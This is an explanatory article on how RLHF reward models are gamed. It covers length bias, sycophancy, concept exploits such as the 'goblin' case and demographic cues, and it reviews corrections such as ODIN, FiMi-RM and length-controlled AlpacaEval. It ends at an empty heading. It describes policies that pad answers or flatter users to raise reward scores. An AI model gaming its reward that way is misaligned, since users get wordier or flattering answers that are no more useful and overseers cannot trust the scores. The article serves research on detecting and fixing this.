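# How reward models are gamed by length, sycophancy, spurious concepts and demographic cues

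## How a reward model is trained and how it can be gamed

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, an estimate of how good the answer is. Developers train it on comparisons in which people, or another AI system, read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in the introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces RLHF's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

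The score only approximates quality, and training a language model hard to raise it tends to expose its errors. Researchers have found reward models that raise or lower a score because an answer is long, agrees with the user, or contains a certain word or topic, or because the text reveals a person's social group. A language model trained on such scores can become wordier or more flattering without becoming more useful.

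### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model that can already answer questions. Developers usually get one by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a general text-predicting model further on example prompts with good answers.

The first step of RLHF proper is to collect preference pairs. A labeller sees a prompt x and two answers, and picks the preferred answer y⁺ over the rejected one y⁻. Preferences can also be inferred indirectly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three public datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 examples with human judgments of long answers to open questions. The StackExchange dataset has 100,000 pairs of technical answers, with the preferred answer decided by upvotes. For RLCD, a language model wrote the better and worse answers under different instructions, for instance with a request for unhelpful output added to the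 prompt, so nobody had to compare them.

In the second step the developers fit the reward model. They often take the SFT model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y). To connect these numbers with the labels they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns paired comparisons into scores. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂:

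P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both leaves it unchanged. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

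Training then minimises the log loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the two answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher, and rises to 2.13 if the rejected answer does. The formula takes into account which answer the labeller picked, but not the reasons for the choice. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that this training amounts to binary classification, in which the network learns to guess which of two answers the labeller picked.

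The third step is to optimise the language model itself, which in this setting has the name "policy". The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The usual objective is:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. In the second, π is the policy in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model it started from. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x). It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy moves towards text that the starting model would rarely have written. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement. Singhal and colleagues normally used 0.04, with 0.12 as a strong setting,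 and found that still larger values hindered learning.

This KL penalty helps limit gaming because a reward model's scores are least trustworthy on text unlike anything in its training data. But the penalty depends only on how far the model has moved from its starting point, so training can still favor a small shift that raises the score a lot without improving the responses.

Two algorithms come up often for this step. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) keeps each change to the policy small and uses an additional learned network to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not need that network. As *DéjàQ* (2026) summarises it, GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and uses the group to estimate how good each one is.

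A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N, the developer draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Users then see only the answers that the reward model ranked first, including any faults in them. Singhal and colleagues ran a crude version that drew eight answers and kept the longest instead of using a reward model. This raised the average length of WebGPT answers from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 141.

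### Where learned reward models remain in use

The r in the objective can come from a short program instead of a learned network. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, or a piece of code comes with tests, the program can return 1 for success and 0 for failure. Developers now do a good deal of their training on such verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that programs can check mathematics, code and retrieval but mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness, where learned reward models are still used. That division seems about right, though some mathematics is also hard to check this way. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) mentions proofs, and answers that can be written correctly in many equivalent ways.

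Two developers' reports from 2026 describe the learned part of the reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* uses rule-based checkers for logic, instruction following and code. For tasks without a checker, it uses a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about an answer before giving its confidence that the answer beats a fixed reference. This model is trained on preference pairs with a loss close to the one above, and its score includes a penalty for length. *DeepSeek-V4* departs further from the classic recipe by dropping the separate single-number reward model for hard-to-verify tasks. Instead, the policy itself judges answers against written rubrics, with only a small set of human annotations. The developers call the resulting scores highly robust, but this is their own assessment.

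At least some pipelines now rely less on the classic reward model. The problem remains, because any judge trained on human preferences can learn the biases in those preferences, whatever form its output takes. Reward models are also used outside RLHF. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) lists best-of-N sampling, filtering training data and automated red-teaming (a machine search for inputs that make a model misbehave). The paper tested five reward models, including the one that topped a standard reward model leaderboard at the time, and still found biases related to length and sycophancy.

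### Why the loss cannot separate "longer" from "better"

Suppose someone asks how to hard-boil an egg and gets two answers:

A. "Boil it for ten minutes."

B. "Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water so it peels easily."

A labeller reasonably prefers B, which contains a second useful instruction. B is also three times as long, at 15 words to 5. A reward model that gives a point for each useful instruction scores B at 2 and A at 1. A reward model that gives a point for every ten words scores B at 1.5 and A at 0.5. B leads by one point under both models, so both have a Bradley–Terry probability of 73% and a loss of 0.31. The loss therefore gives no reason to prefer the model that counts instructions over the one that counts words.

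It takes a different kind of answer to pull them apart:

C. "Boil it for ten minutes, and by ten minutes I mean ten whole minutes, really."

C has 15 words and one instruction. If the labeller prefers B to C, the instruction-counter's loss on that pair is again 0.31, while the word-counter scores the two answers equally and has a loss of 0.69. In principle, such pairs let training distinguish the instruction-counter from the word-counter, but in practice it depends on how many there are. If they make up 5 in every 100 and the rest look like A and B, the word-counter's average loss is about 0.33 against 0.31, which is only a small difference for training to use.

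Length in this example is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label but does not itself make the answer better. A longer answer may well be more informative, as Singhal and colleagues grant, and length is then a fair sign of quality. But a policy trained against the word-counter also earns a point for every ten words of padding, which is much easier to produce than another useful fact about eggs. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that optimisation drifts towards surface features because they are easier to generate than better reasoning.

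In the egg example, the labeller did nothing wrong, and the two features happened to occur together. Labellers can also reward the spurious feature itself, such as by picking the answer that flatters them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues draw this as a direct arrow from the spurious feature to the label, and they argue that a bigger dataset does not fix it. That seems right if the added data is of the same kind. Extra pairs like B and C would help with the word-counter, but only if labellers judged them on substance, and a labeller who likes long answers may choose C over A.

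This problem is worse because a single score has to reflect so many things. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, on preference data, lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface used for the comparison. A label records only the annotator's choice, not which of these factors drove it.

Reward hacking, as the term applies to these cases, means getting a higher score from a reward function without improving what the score was meant to measure. A stricter definition, which the survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues credits to Skalse and co-authors, also requires performance on the true objective to fall. A padded answer that is exactly as useful as the short one counts as hacking only under the looser definition, because the padding doesn't leave the reader worse off. The looser definition is easier to apply,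 since nobody observes the true objective directly.

Growth in length is not always reward hacking. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a paper on the Nvidia model of that name, reports that responses lengthened rapidly during RLHF but argues that this was not hacking. Most of the growth was in the reasoning trace, the working that the model writes before its final answer, and the reward model judged only the final answer. Nvidia still added a length control to cut redundant thinking.

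### Four exploits

Answer C is the length exploit in miniature: the same advice, more words, a higher score.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth. Suppose a user states a wrong date and asks for confirmation. A reward model that favours sycophancy scores an answer that opens with "Yes, you are correct" higher than one that corrects the date, perhaps because labellers preferred answers that told them they were right.

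In a concept exploit, a response scores higher merely because it contains a particular topic, word or surface pattern. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an odd case. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality on request, and the reward for that personality turned out to favour creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than outputs for the same task without those words.

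With demographic cues, a reward model often scores an answer too low rather than too high. For example, it might score correct advice about a lease lower in African American English than the same advice in standard American English. The cue can also be in the prompt, as when users mention their religion. Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, a cue that shifts both scores equally changes neither the loss nor the ranking. Such a shift could still do harm where someone compares scores across prompts, for example to filter training data.

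### Three links of evidence

To document one of these exploits fully, a researcher has to show that the preference labels favour the feature more than quality would justify, that the reward model's scores also favour it, and that the policy's answers shift in the same direction after optimisation, through either training or best-of-N sampling.

Singhal and colleagues found evidence of length bias in the preference data, the reward model and the trained policy. They checked how often the rule "pick the longer answer" matched the label, and found that all three of their datasets slightly favoured longer answers. The scores from the reward model they trained on WebGPT had a correlation of 0.72 with length, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. After PPO with that reward model, the average answer had grown from 100 tokens to 230. This increase is large compared with the slight imbalance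 in the data, and the difference needs its own explanation.

No single link is strong evidence on its own. Labels may favor longer answers because the longer answers in that dataset really were better. A correlation between length and score could have the same explanation, so the better experiments use counterfactual pairs, which are two texts that differ in one feature and are otherwise as alike as possible. Even when the scores favor a feature, the effect may not reach the user, because the policy may never produce that feature or the penalty weighted by β may outweigh the extra reward.

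A change in the policy can have several causes at once. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to the Nerdy reward, but it also found creature words throughout the supervised fine-tuning data of a later model, GPT-5.5. Such data can include earlier models' outputs, so a habit can persist after the reward that started it is gone. The goblin case provides strong evidence about the scores and the policy but none about the labels, because OpenAI refers to a "reward signal" in its post without saying whether a model trained on human preferences produced it.

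## Length: how much of the reward gain was extra words

Since some of the earliest work on RLHF, language models trained with it have tended to write longer answers. Researchers mostly treated this as a complication in measuring quality. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that increased length accounted for between a little under half and nearly all of the reward gain in the small models they trained.

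### What earlier papers had noticed

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes training models to summarise Reddit posts. The models wrote longer summaries than the human-written references. The researchers explained that labellers preferred longer summaries within the task's range of 24 to 48 tokens, presumably because these covered more of the post.

The researchers then estimated what the labellers would have chosen between summaries of equal length. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted each choice from the identity of the two models and the log of the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then set that log to zero. The preference for the RLHF summaries over the references dropped by about 5%, but labellers would still have picked the largest model's summaries about 65% of the time, so length explained only a small part of the improvement in that task.

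The same paper has early evidence of a reward model that overvalues length. Labellers edited summaries to improve them, and the researchers measured how often other people and the reward model ranked the edited version higher. When the edit shortened the summary, people ranked it higher 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 62.6% of the time (an appendix table gives 66.0%). When the edit lengthened the summary, the rates were almost equal, at 88.6% for people and 89.2% for the reward model.

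*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) addressed length bias in its instructions to labellers. When comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one, labellers had to imagine that each summary's length was its budget and say which summary used its budget better. Under these instructions, length had no significant effect on judged quality. Labellers' preference for longer summaries therefore seems to depend partly on the question they are answering.

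In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that uses language models to simulate human labellers, human labellers picked the longer of two outputs 62% of the time. The starting model's outputs averaged 278 characters. Best-of-16 raised the average to 570, and PPO raised it to 637. The paper gives the PPO figure in tokens but almost certainly means characters, because its outputs were limited to 300 tokens. It describes the increase in length as a major difference between the models but does not work out how much of the improvement came from length.

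### Comparing answers of the same length

Singhal and colleagues applied the usual training procedure to their three datasets. The answers average 169 tokens in WebGPT, 236 in Stack (the StackExchange data) and 45 in RLCD, which consists of 40,000 pairs of conversational replies. All the models were versions of Llama-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model. To save memory, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. They ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps on each dataset and compared the models' answers to 500 prompts held back from training.

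| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain in reward at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The correlations come from groups of eight answers to the same prompt. Some questions need longer answers than others, so comparing answers across questions would confuse that difference with the effect of length on the reward model's scores.

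To get the last two rows, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after PPO into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket they subtracted the average score before PPO from the average score after it. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers:

gain at equal length = Σ (n_b / n) · (mean score after PPO in bucket b − mean score before PPO in bucket b)

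Here n_b is the number of answers from both models in bucket b, and n is the total across all buckets. The researchers call this quantity the non-length reward gain.

Suppose a model usually writes 100-token answers, which score 0, and occasionally writes 200-token answers, which score 1. After PPO, it writes almost only 200-token answers. Its average score has risen by nearly one point, but answers of each length score the same as before, so the formula gives a gain of zero at equal length.

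For WebGPT, nearly all of the reward gain came from longer answers. The trained policy's average score was 0.82 higher than that of the model it started from, but only 0.02 higher when the researchers compared answers of similar length. The published figure for the share of the gain that remained is 2.0%, presumably calculated from unrounded scores, since 0.02 divided by 0.82 is 2.4%.

A second run with a stronger KL penalty supports the same conclusion. On WebGPT, the total reward gain fell from 0.82 to 0.20, while the gain at equal length was 0.03, about the same as before. So the stronger penalty removed most of the gain that came from length.

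None of this proves that the extra words were padding. The paper prints one WebGPT question that asks which mixture a magnet will separate. Before PPO, the model's entire answer was "paper cups and plastic cups". Afterwards, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then spent most of a long paragraph explaining why a magnet would not work on the other mixtures, with some dubious chemistry. The new answer is better, but it is also padded. Sorting answers by length can't separate the reward for the right choice from the reward for the extra explanation.

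### A reward that only counts tokens

Singhal and colleagues therefore tried the reverse experiment. They threw away the reward model and ran PPO with a reward that depends only on length:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y) / L − 1|

Here len(y) is the number of tokens in the answer and L is a target length. If L is 150, a 150-token answer gets a reward of 1, and answers of 75 or 225 tokens get 0.5. The formula doesn't include the prompt or the words of the answer, so an off-topic answer of the right length would get the full reward. The policy's text stayed sensible mainly because of the KL penalty.

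On WebGPT, answers from the policy trained only on length won 56% of comparisons with the starting model's answers, against 58% for ordinary PPO. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. Since 50% would mean no improvement, the length-only reward gained six points on WebGPT, compared with eight for ordinary PPO, and 14 on RLCD, compared with 13. With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of roughly two points, so the differences between the two policies could be due to chance.

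This result is stronger evidence against the reward model than the bucket analysis. It suggests that a training signal learned from thousands of preference judgments did about as well, on this measure, as counting tokens up to a sensible target. The longer answers may still have been better. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to text the starting model might have written anyway, and if that model writes more, it will often include more information. The length-only policy may well have improved for that reason. If so, little of the improvement can be credited to the reward model, since a one-line formula could produce it too.

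### Attempts to keep the answers short

If length were a side effect of PPO, it should be possible to suppress it and keep the rest of the gain. Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO:

- A stronger KL penalty (β = 0.12).
- Reward scaling, which subtracts a running average from the scores and divides by their running standard deviation, to damp fluctuations in training.
- Omission of any answer that runs more than 24 tokens past the starting average. A randomly chosen answer from the same batch takes its place.
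- A length penalty, in the form of an extra reward term that shrinks as the answer grows and turns negative once the answer is longer than the starting average.

They also tried three changes to the reward model's training data. Balancing drops pairs until, for a given difference in length, the longer answer is preferred as often as the shorter one. Random pairing adds pairs that rank a prompt's own rejected answer above an answer to a different prompt. This encourages the reward model to score relevant answers higher, though it doesn't target length directly. Truncation keeps only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had little confidence, which make up about half the data.

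The table gives the average length in tokens after each change, followed by the win rate against ordinary PPO.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Ordinary PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Omitting long answers | 127, 48% | training failed | training failed |
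| Length penalty | training failed | training failed | 72, 44% |
| Balanced data | no result given | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Random pairing | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Truncated data | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

Every change to PPO produced longer answers than the starting model's and a lower reward than ordinary PPO. Four of the six runs with omission or a length penalty, including both on Stack, failed to train. Singhal and colleagues concluded that length is hard to separate from reward after the fact.

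One WebGPT result is more encouraging. Reward scaling cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers still won 49% of comparisons with the longer ones. About 100 tokens of the growth under ordinary PPO seem to have brought no measurable improvement. The growth up to about 130 tokens may have been useful, and the rest looks like reward hacking in the looser sense.

Balancing the data worked very well on Stack. The policy's answers were shorter than the starting model's (148 tokens against 203) and beat ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. On RLCD, however, the scores remained strongly correlated with length after balancing, and the resulting policy did worse than ordinary PPO.

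Balancing also made the reward models less accurate. Reward models trained on the unmodified data agreed with held-out labels 62% of the time on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD. Every change to the data except random pairing lowered this accuracy. Some loss is unavoidable if the held-out pairs favour longer answers as the training pairs do, because a reward model that ignores length loses a cue that helps predict those labels. Always picking the longer answer is right 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The WebGPT reward model was only about six points more accurate than this rule, so it had very little other signal to use once length was removed.

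### Why the reward model gets the blame

Singhal and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the reward model, with fairly good evidence. PPO raises whatever score the reward model supplies. Their changes to PPO shortened the answers, but the relation between length and reward looked much the same. On Stack, at least, they got answers that were both shorter and better by changing the reward model's training data.

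Two smaller experiments in the appendix strengthen the case. In the first, the researchers trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, in which labellers chose the less harmful of two replies. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, perhaps because a short refusal is usually harmless. PPO with this reward model did not lengthen the answers, so PPO does not always lengthen text. In the second, they replaced PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Answers still grew, from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT and from 203 to 248 on Stack. This counts against PPO as the cause, but it also suggests that the problem comes from learning from these pairs, with or without a separate reward model.

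To see what the reward models had learned, the researchers trained them for five passes through the data and recorded, for each pair, the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. They averaged this gap over every pass but the first. For most pairs the average was near zero, so the reward models had learned little from them. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs with a large positive average, and the shorter one in pairs with a large negative average, where the reward model was confidently wrong. The reward models were relying on length in both cases.

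This explains why a slight imbalance in the labels doesn't fully account for the length bias. The reward models seem to have learned little from most pairs, which were too hard for them, and mostly from the easy ones, where length predicted the preferred response. Balancing the data removes the imbalance but doesn't make the hard pairs easier to learn from.

A separate group, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), reached a similar diagnosis in the same month in *Loose lips sink ships*. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, scored 4,000 answers with it, and found that scores rose strongly with length. They too used models of about 7 billion parameters. They describe length as a confounder, related to both the content of an answer and its label, and suspect that annotators tend to prefer longer text. Their data mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, so the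 result does not conflict with the negative correlation for harmlessness alone.

### How far the result reaches

In the length-only experiment, Singhal and colleagues used language models to judge the answers, in a panel of 12 simulated annotators that followed the scheme from AlpacaFarm. If these judges are biased toward long answers, a policy trained to write longer ones will win comparisons whether or not it has improved.

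This worry is partly justified. In *AlpacaFarm*, simulated annotators picked the longer output 64% of the time, compared with 62% for people. They also agreed with the majority of human annotators about as often as a single human did, at 65% against 66%. The simulated judges therefore don't seem much more biased towards length than crowdworkers, but this is only modestly reassuring if the crowdworkers are biased too. In the same study, people rated a 7-billion-parameter PPO model slightly above ChatGPT, with win rates of 55% and 53% against a common reference. The researchers thought this was probably because they had told ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) calls the work of Singhal and colleagues the cleanest precedent for mistaking length for quality, and says that GPT-4 also prefers verbose answers when it acts as a judge.

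But the judges' preference for longer answers cannot explain all of the win rates. They had no clear preference between 128-token and 230-token answers on WebGPT, and on Stack they favoured 148-token answers over 257-token ones. If they had mainly rewarded length, they would have chosen the longer answers both times. The safest reading is that the length-only reward reproduced most of the improvement that these judges could detect. Singhal and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with human raters, so it is unknown whether people would have judged the same way. Later evaluations correct win rates for length, which would have been a stronger test.

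Stack fits the broader claim less well, since about half of its gain remained when answers of equal length were compared. Singhal and colleagues offer two reasons. Other qualities, such as a working solution, may earn reward on technical questions, and the Stack answers had little room to grow. The second reason matters for interpreting the 53.4%, because the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens when sampling, and the average Stack answer after PPO was already at that cap. With a higher cap, the answers would probably have kept growing, and length might have accounted for more of the gain. On the other hand, the Stack starting model left a lot to improve. Asked how to detect that a power cord had come unplugged, it replied with little more than a list of links.

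The models were also small and, by 2026, old. When Singhal and colleagues trained reward models with 13 billion parameters as a check, accuracy rose only slightly. That is weak evidence about much larger models, or about reward models trained on more careful labels, so we can't assume that the 98% figure for WebGPT applies to a current commercial system.

The tendency has persisted in newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), RLHF with standard GRPO doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a much newer open model of similar size, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a benchmark of difficult chat prompts. A modified version of the training improved chat quality at least as much while barely increasing length, so most of the extra tokens were unnecessary. Fein and colleagues also found correlations of roughly 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score in recent reward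 models whose training was supposed to remove length bias. These are rank correlations and were not calculated within groups of answers to the same prompt, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.72 on WebGPT.

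## Length corrections and the opposite error

Singhal and colleagues found that adjusting PPO or the training pairs rarely kept answers short without making them worse. Other researchers have tried to isolate the part of the score that comes from length and remove it. The simplest method is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount for every token or character:

corrected score = r(x, y) − α · len(y)

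Subtracting a fixed penalty per character assumes that each extra character raises the score by the same amount and that the developer knows that amount. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tested a penalty of one point per 1,000 characters on 33 reward models. The average absolute correlation between score and length fell only from 0.29 to 0.21. Reward models use different scales, so one point may be trivial for one model and decisive for another. The researchers also found that the penalty could make a reward model favour shorter answers.

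More elaborate corrections learn the effect of length from data.

### A small model that learns the shortcut

Shen and colleagues trained two reward models together, a main one with 7 billion parameters and a small one with 560 million. They combined the outputs by multiplication, a technique known as product of experts:

r̂(x, y) ∝ r_main(x, y) · r_small(x, y)

The small model is meant to absorb the effect of length. After training, the researchers discard it and run PPO with the main model alone.

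This might work because training pushes the main model hardest on the pairs where length is misleading. Each model's output can be treated as the probability that an answer is the preferred one. If the labeller preferred the longer answer, and the small model gives it 80% and the main model 50%, the combined probability is 80%, so the main model gains little by learning to favour length. If the labeller preferred the shorter answer, the small model gives it only 20%, and the main model has to give it 80% just to bring the combined probability up to 50%.

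The formula has no term for length. Shen and colleagues instead assume that a small network with a higher learning rate will pick up coarse patterns, and that length is the most important of these. They also add random noise to the small model's input, which blurs the meaning of the words but doesn't change how many there are.

The small model does seem to have learned about length. When the researchers ran PPO with its score alone, the average answer grew from 513 to 684, about as much as with an ordinary reward model (689). These figures are probably in characters, since answers were capped at 512 tokens. A separate reward model, built on the open model GPT-J, scored the longer answers below those of the starting model.

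PPO with the main model produced answers with an average length of 586. Human annotators preferred these answers to those from ordinary PPO, with a win rate of 57%. But the main model's scores still rose with length. The rank correlation between score and length (which compares orderings instead of raw numbers) fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for reward models built on BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for those built on LLaMA. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not remove the bias completely.

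### Two scores from one network

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give the second part of the reward model an explicit job. Their reward model has two output layers, or heads, on top of a shared network. One head gives a quality score q and the other a length score ℓ. Training fits the sum of the two to the labels:

ranking loss = −log σ([q(y⁺) + ℓ(y⁺)] − [q(y⁻) + ℓ(y⁻)])

Adding scores inside σ is equivalent to multiplying probabilities and rescaling them, so this is close to a product of experts. The difference is a second term, which uses the correlation ρ between each head's score and the number of tokens:

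length loss = |ρ(q, len)| − ρ(ℓ, len)

This reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. A third term pushes the two heads' weights to be perpendicular, so that they draw on different features of the text. The researchers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality score alone.

They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model and 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. Kendall's rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out labels fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

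Chen and colleagues controlled for length by comparing policies whose answers had similar average lengths. In a small study with eight students, the raters preferred the policies trained with ODIN to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. This held at all three lengths tested.

Both reward models were much less accurate when the labeller had preferred the shorter answer. The ordinary model agreed with the labeller 86.8% of the time when the longer answer was preferred, but 39.3% of the time when the shorter one was. For ODIN, the figures were 82.4% and 45.4%. ODIN therefore still did worse than chance when the shorter answer was preferred, even though its scores had almost no correlation with length.

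One possible reason is that ODIN calculates the correlation over batches that mix many prompts, while each label compares two answers to the same prompt. Another is that longer answers in this dataset often have better content, so even a judge that ignored length would tend to pick them.

### Correcting the scores after training

Huang and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores afterwards. They assume that each score is the sum of an underlying reward r* and a bias b that depends only on length:

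r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(len(y))

To estimate b, they take a large set of scored answers and fit a smooth line through the plot of score against length. Their method is locally weighted regression, which fits a straight line around each length and gives nearby points more weight. If f(len) is the height of the fitted line, the correction is:

corrected gap = [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] − [f(len(y₁)) − f(len(y₂))]

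Suppose a long answer scores 2.3 and a short one 1.5. If answers of those lengths usually score 2.0 and 1.0, the long answer should lead by 1.0 from length alone. It leads by only 0.8, so after the correction the short answer is ahead by 0.2.

The correction needs no new labels or training, and it processed 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on a single processor. Across the 33 reward models, it cut the average correlation with length from 0.29 to 0.02. Huang and colleagues also combined the correction with a length penalty, which raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The same approach works for other features that a program can count. Correcting for headers, lists and bold text raised accuracy by 1.86 points.

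The weak point is the assumption that two answers have the same true quality on average, whatever their lengths. If longer answers in the dataset really are better, the fitted line includes that advantage, and the correction removes it along with the bias. If all the 15-word answers were like answer B in the egg example, and all the 5-word answers were like A, the correction would erase all of the lead that B gets from its second instruction.

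### Fitting a curve

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, object that earlier corrections either ignore the shape of the relation between length and score or assume it is a straight line. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts with an ordinary reward model and adds a small network f that receives only the length of an answer. This network learns to track the reward model's score r as closely as it can from length alone:

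fitting loss = −|ρ(r, f(len))|

The reward model then trains on the usual preference loss, plus a penalty for any remaining correlation with the curve:

debiasing loss = preference loss + |ρ(r, f(len))|

The two networks take turns, switching every eight steps, so the curve keeps up as the reward model changes.

The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped slightly. A fixed penalty per token can't match this shape, because a penalty large enough for short answers would be too large for long ones. This objection applies less to Huang and colleagues' method, which fits many local lines and so can also follow a bend.

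Zhao and colleagues compared four reward models on pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The table shows each model's agreement with the labels when the preferred answer was longer and when it was shorter.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, longer | Qwen2.5-7B, shorter | Gemma2-9B, longer | Gemma2-9B, shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
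| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

FiMi-RM came closest to being equally accurate in both cases. Its overall accuracy was about the same as the ordinary reward model's, slightly lower with Qwen and slightly higher with Gemma. The researchers argue that the drop in accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better is a good sign, because a model that simply picks the longer answer gets all of those pairs right. That seems fair, although some of the drop could also come from rejecting longer answers that deserved to win.

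### The same correction for an AI judge

AI judges can have the same bias. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. A model's score is its win rate, which developers could raise by making the model wordier. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length.

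They first fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

P(model wins) = σ(model term + φ · tanh(Δlen / s) + instruction term)

Here Δlen is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect for that model. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference counts for little more than a large one. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The researchers then set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had used much the same method on human choices.

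Before the correction, GPT-4's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. Afterwards, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 models and a p-value of 0.07, the evidence for that increase is suggestive but not conclusive.

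A developer could game the correction itself by cutting an answer short whenever the model was doing badly, since the regression would then attribute the loss to length. Dubois and colleagues guard against this by slightly restricting φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first.

Researchers now use the length-controlled win rate to test corrections to reward models. Huang and colleagues scored several answers to each prompt with corrected reward models and ran DPO on the best and worst. The length-controlled win rate was about 9.5 points higher for Llama 3 8B and about 7 points higher for Gemma 2 9B than with uncorrected scores. In a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B, Zhao and colleagues raised it from 58.6% to 62.2% and shortened the average answer from 254 tokens to 174.

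These results are encouraging, but the test has the same weakness as the corrections. If shorter answers lose because they leave out something useful, the regression may treat that loss as a length effect and remove it. The uncorrected win rate is better evidence here because the judge's bias would work against shorter answers. In Zhao and colleagues' results, that rate also rose, from 61.7% to 67.3%.

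### Newer reward models can penalise long answers

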